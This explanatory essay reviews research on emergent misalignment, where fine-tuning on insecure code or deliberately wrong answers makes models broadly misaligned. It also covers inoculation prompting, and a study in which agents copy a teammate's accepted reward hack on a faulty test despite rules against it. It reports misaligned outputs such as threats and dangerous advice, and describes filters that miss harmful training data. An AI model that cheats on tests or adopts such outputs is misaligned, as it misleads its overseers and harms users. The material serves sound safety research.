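After training on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice when users asked about topics unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misalignment in 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to 48 questions that Betley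 and colleagues had fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer because they chose the eight after seeing which questions produced interesting behaviour.

Their explanation is that a request for flawed code accounts for the flaws without malice on the assistant's part. Invented figures show how this could work. Suppose one assistant in 100 is malicious. When a user asks for ordinary code, a malicious assistant plants a flaw 90 percent of the time, and a well-meaning one leaves a flaw by accident 5 percent of the time. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 0.9/0.05, or 18, so three flawed answers in a row raise the probability of malice from 1 percent to 98 percent. If the user asks for a flaw, both kinds of assistant supply one equally often, so the probability stays at 1 percent.

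The accidental 5 percent matters because an honest error could easily explain one flawed program, but not thousands in a row. Flaws in code that people really wrote are occasional and mostly look like errors, so a model that made this kind of inference would have less reason to conclude that the programmers were malicious.

The experiment suggests that a model can respond to the apparent reason for an act when the context includes it, as a driving network might if the log recorded the siren. But later work shows that the effect is less consistent than it first appeared.

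*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and tested for it in 12 open models, training each on insecure and secure code in two separate runs. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became more misaligned when trained on insecure code in both runs. Three others did so in one run. In one example, DeepSeek was asked to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who betrayed it. The version trained on secure code ended the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code threatened the person with a gun. On average, the affected models had learned 93 percent of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so developers could often avoid it by stopping the training early.

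Those comparisons used the secure dataset as the control, so they do not test the effect of a stated reason. Nadaf tested it in the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found no such benefit. Models trained on the insecure data gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the educational data 4.5 to 8.0 percent. A more sensitive measurement did find a difference in the expected direction, as the first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7 percent harder than the first step on the educational version. At this size, the stated reason evidently had some influence on training but not enough to reduce misaligned answers.

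Dubiński and colleagues also found some misalignment in the educational control. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when they presented the same questions as material for a class, it gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, including that women belong in the kitchen. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3 percent. GPT-4.1 had learned to behave differently in a classroom, but not that the exception covered only requests for flawed code. A car with the same fault would make way for ambulances correctly but drive badly in other ways whenever it heard a siren.

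### Plausible errors and obvious falsehoods

If models respond to apparent intent, training on answers that look like honest errors should do less harm than training on answers that nobody could believe. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless subjects such as arithmetic, trivia and cooking. They had a model write wrong answers and then make them more wrong, and sorted the results into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the mildest answer was Madrid and the most extreme was that the tower was floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

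The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level of error. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent after training on the mildest errors to over 60 percent after training on the most extreme. Before training, the model had also assigned the extreme answers a lower probability of being correct than the milder ones. The researchers describe this as the model disbelieving those answers, and argue that training a model to state what it disbelieves causes the misalignment.

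Extreme answers are also stranger in other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that disbelief is the cause. A second experiment kept the falsehood constant. For each of 12 facts, one dataset came from a model told to assert a false version and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the false version was true. Training on the second dataset produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. It also made the trained model more likely to represent the falsehood as true internally. The two datasets still differed in wording, but Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content, flagged at most 2.2 percent of either. A developer who relied on it would have had little warning.

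By contrast, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice. The two results may be compatible, because a small arithmetic slip looks innocent while subtly bad medical advice may look like an attempt to deceive. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. In all these experiments, a language model wrote the wrong answers because it was told to, so the mild ones only resemble honest errors.

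### Telling the model that the behaviour was requested

Developers can supply a reason for bad behaviour in the training examples. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction asking for that behaviour to the examples, then leave it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues first tried this on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

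They then trained it on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model still learned to write insecure code, but was much less misaligned elsewhere. An instruction that described the code as subtly flawed also worked, but a similar one that did not mention flaws did not, so the content of the instruction mattered. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method cut misaligned answers from about 20 percent to about 3 percent in GPT-4.1-mini.

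Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model only on programming solutions that cheated by returning the answer to one visible test. With two of the four instructions they tested, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. The instructions that produced the most bad behaviour before training usually gave the best protection. But small changes in wording could weaken the method. In a test of whether a model would agree with a user's wrong answer, replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" made an instruction much less effective.

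This is weaker evidence that models recognise good reasons than it may seem. An instruction to be evil does not justify writing insecure code. According to Tan and colleagues, it works because it makes the code less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The educational request might work in the same way. If so, a model could treat "there is an ambulance behind you" and "you are a reckless driver" as equally good explanations for driving through a red light. Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with examples in which it is hard to see bad intent, where an assistant merely expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for recorder music played out of tune.

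Inoculation also does not prevent all of the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction, and found that harmless instructions, such as one telling it to be truth-seeking, could still bring out misaligned answers. A developer must also know what is wrong with the examples before writing the instruction, so somebody would have to identify the hurried drivers in a log before inoculation could help.

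### Copying an accepted shortcut

A model can also pick up a violation without training, by reading what others have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied AI agents, which are language models that can open files and run code. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

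Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent broke the rule, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap may come from the problems themselves, since a problem on which one agent cheated would probably lead the next to cheat too. But when Vaid set the number of accepted cheats in the record, a single one raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent in OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

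The colleagues in this study were AI agents, and no people took part. Vaid did not retrain the agents, so they learned nothing lasting. The study is therefore relevant to learning from human conduct only by analogy, though the agents resemble new workers who pick up a routine violation from their colleagues.

Approval explains some of the copying. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Agents working alone, with no cheat to copy, broke the rule in 30 of 68 cases after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents with an empty team record and no such sentence broke it in four of 68. But copying was still common after the audit line was added, so agents probably also copied because the record showed them how to pass the test. Some agents may also have thought the faulty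 test was correct, since GPT-4.1's copying fell from 86 to 44 percent when it read a note saying that the test was faulty.

The agents' own explanations are a less reliable guide, but some appealed to custom. In a similar experiment reported in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), 13.7 percent of the agents who cheated after a message from a cheating teammate described cheating as normal practice, compared with 3.4 percent of those who cheated when the teammate had stayed silent.

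### What the models have learned

Researchers disagree about what happens inside a model that becomes misaligned. Nadaf contrasts two accounts. In the first, the model treats bad examples as evidence about who wrote them and adopts that kind of author's character everywhere. In the second, training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour. Only the first account involves anything like inferring a person's intent.

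To test these accounts, Nadaf had a model process identical text after descriptions of a reckless speaker and a careful one, and recorded the pattern of differences in its internal activity. Suppressing this pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to an untrained copy raised them to as much as 45.4 percent. These results fit the first account. However, suppressing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the pattern may be something the model needs for the task rather than a separate representation of the author. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Removing the pattern associated with insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned, which would be odd if both kinds of training taught the same character.

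Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that changing only the format of the examples, from advice to code or the reverse, significantly reduced misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this turned out to be largely due to differences in answer length. Such artefacts probably do not explain all of the misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), 104 control runs caused almost no misalignment on average, although nearly all of them used the same prompts and format as the harmful data, with different answers.

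The datasets are also artificial, since most contain only bad examples, whereas real text mixes good and bad. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that training on natural human data caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent.

Mixing good data with bad does not remove the danger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 22.3 percent of the time when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code. A developer who tested it only with ordinary questions would have concluded that the bad examples had done no harm.
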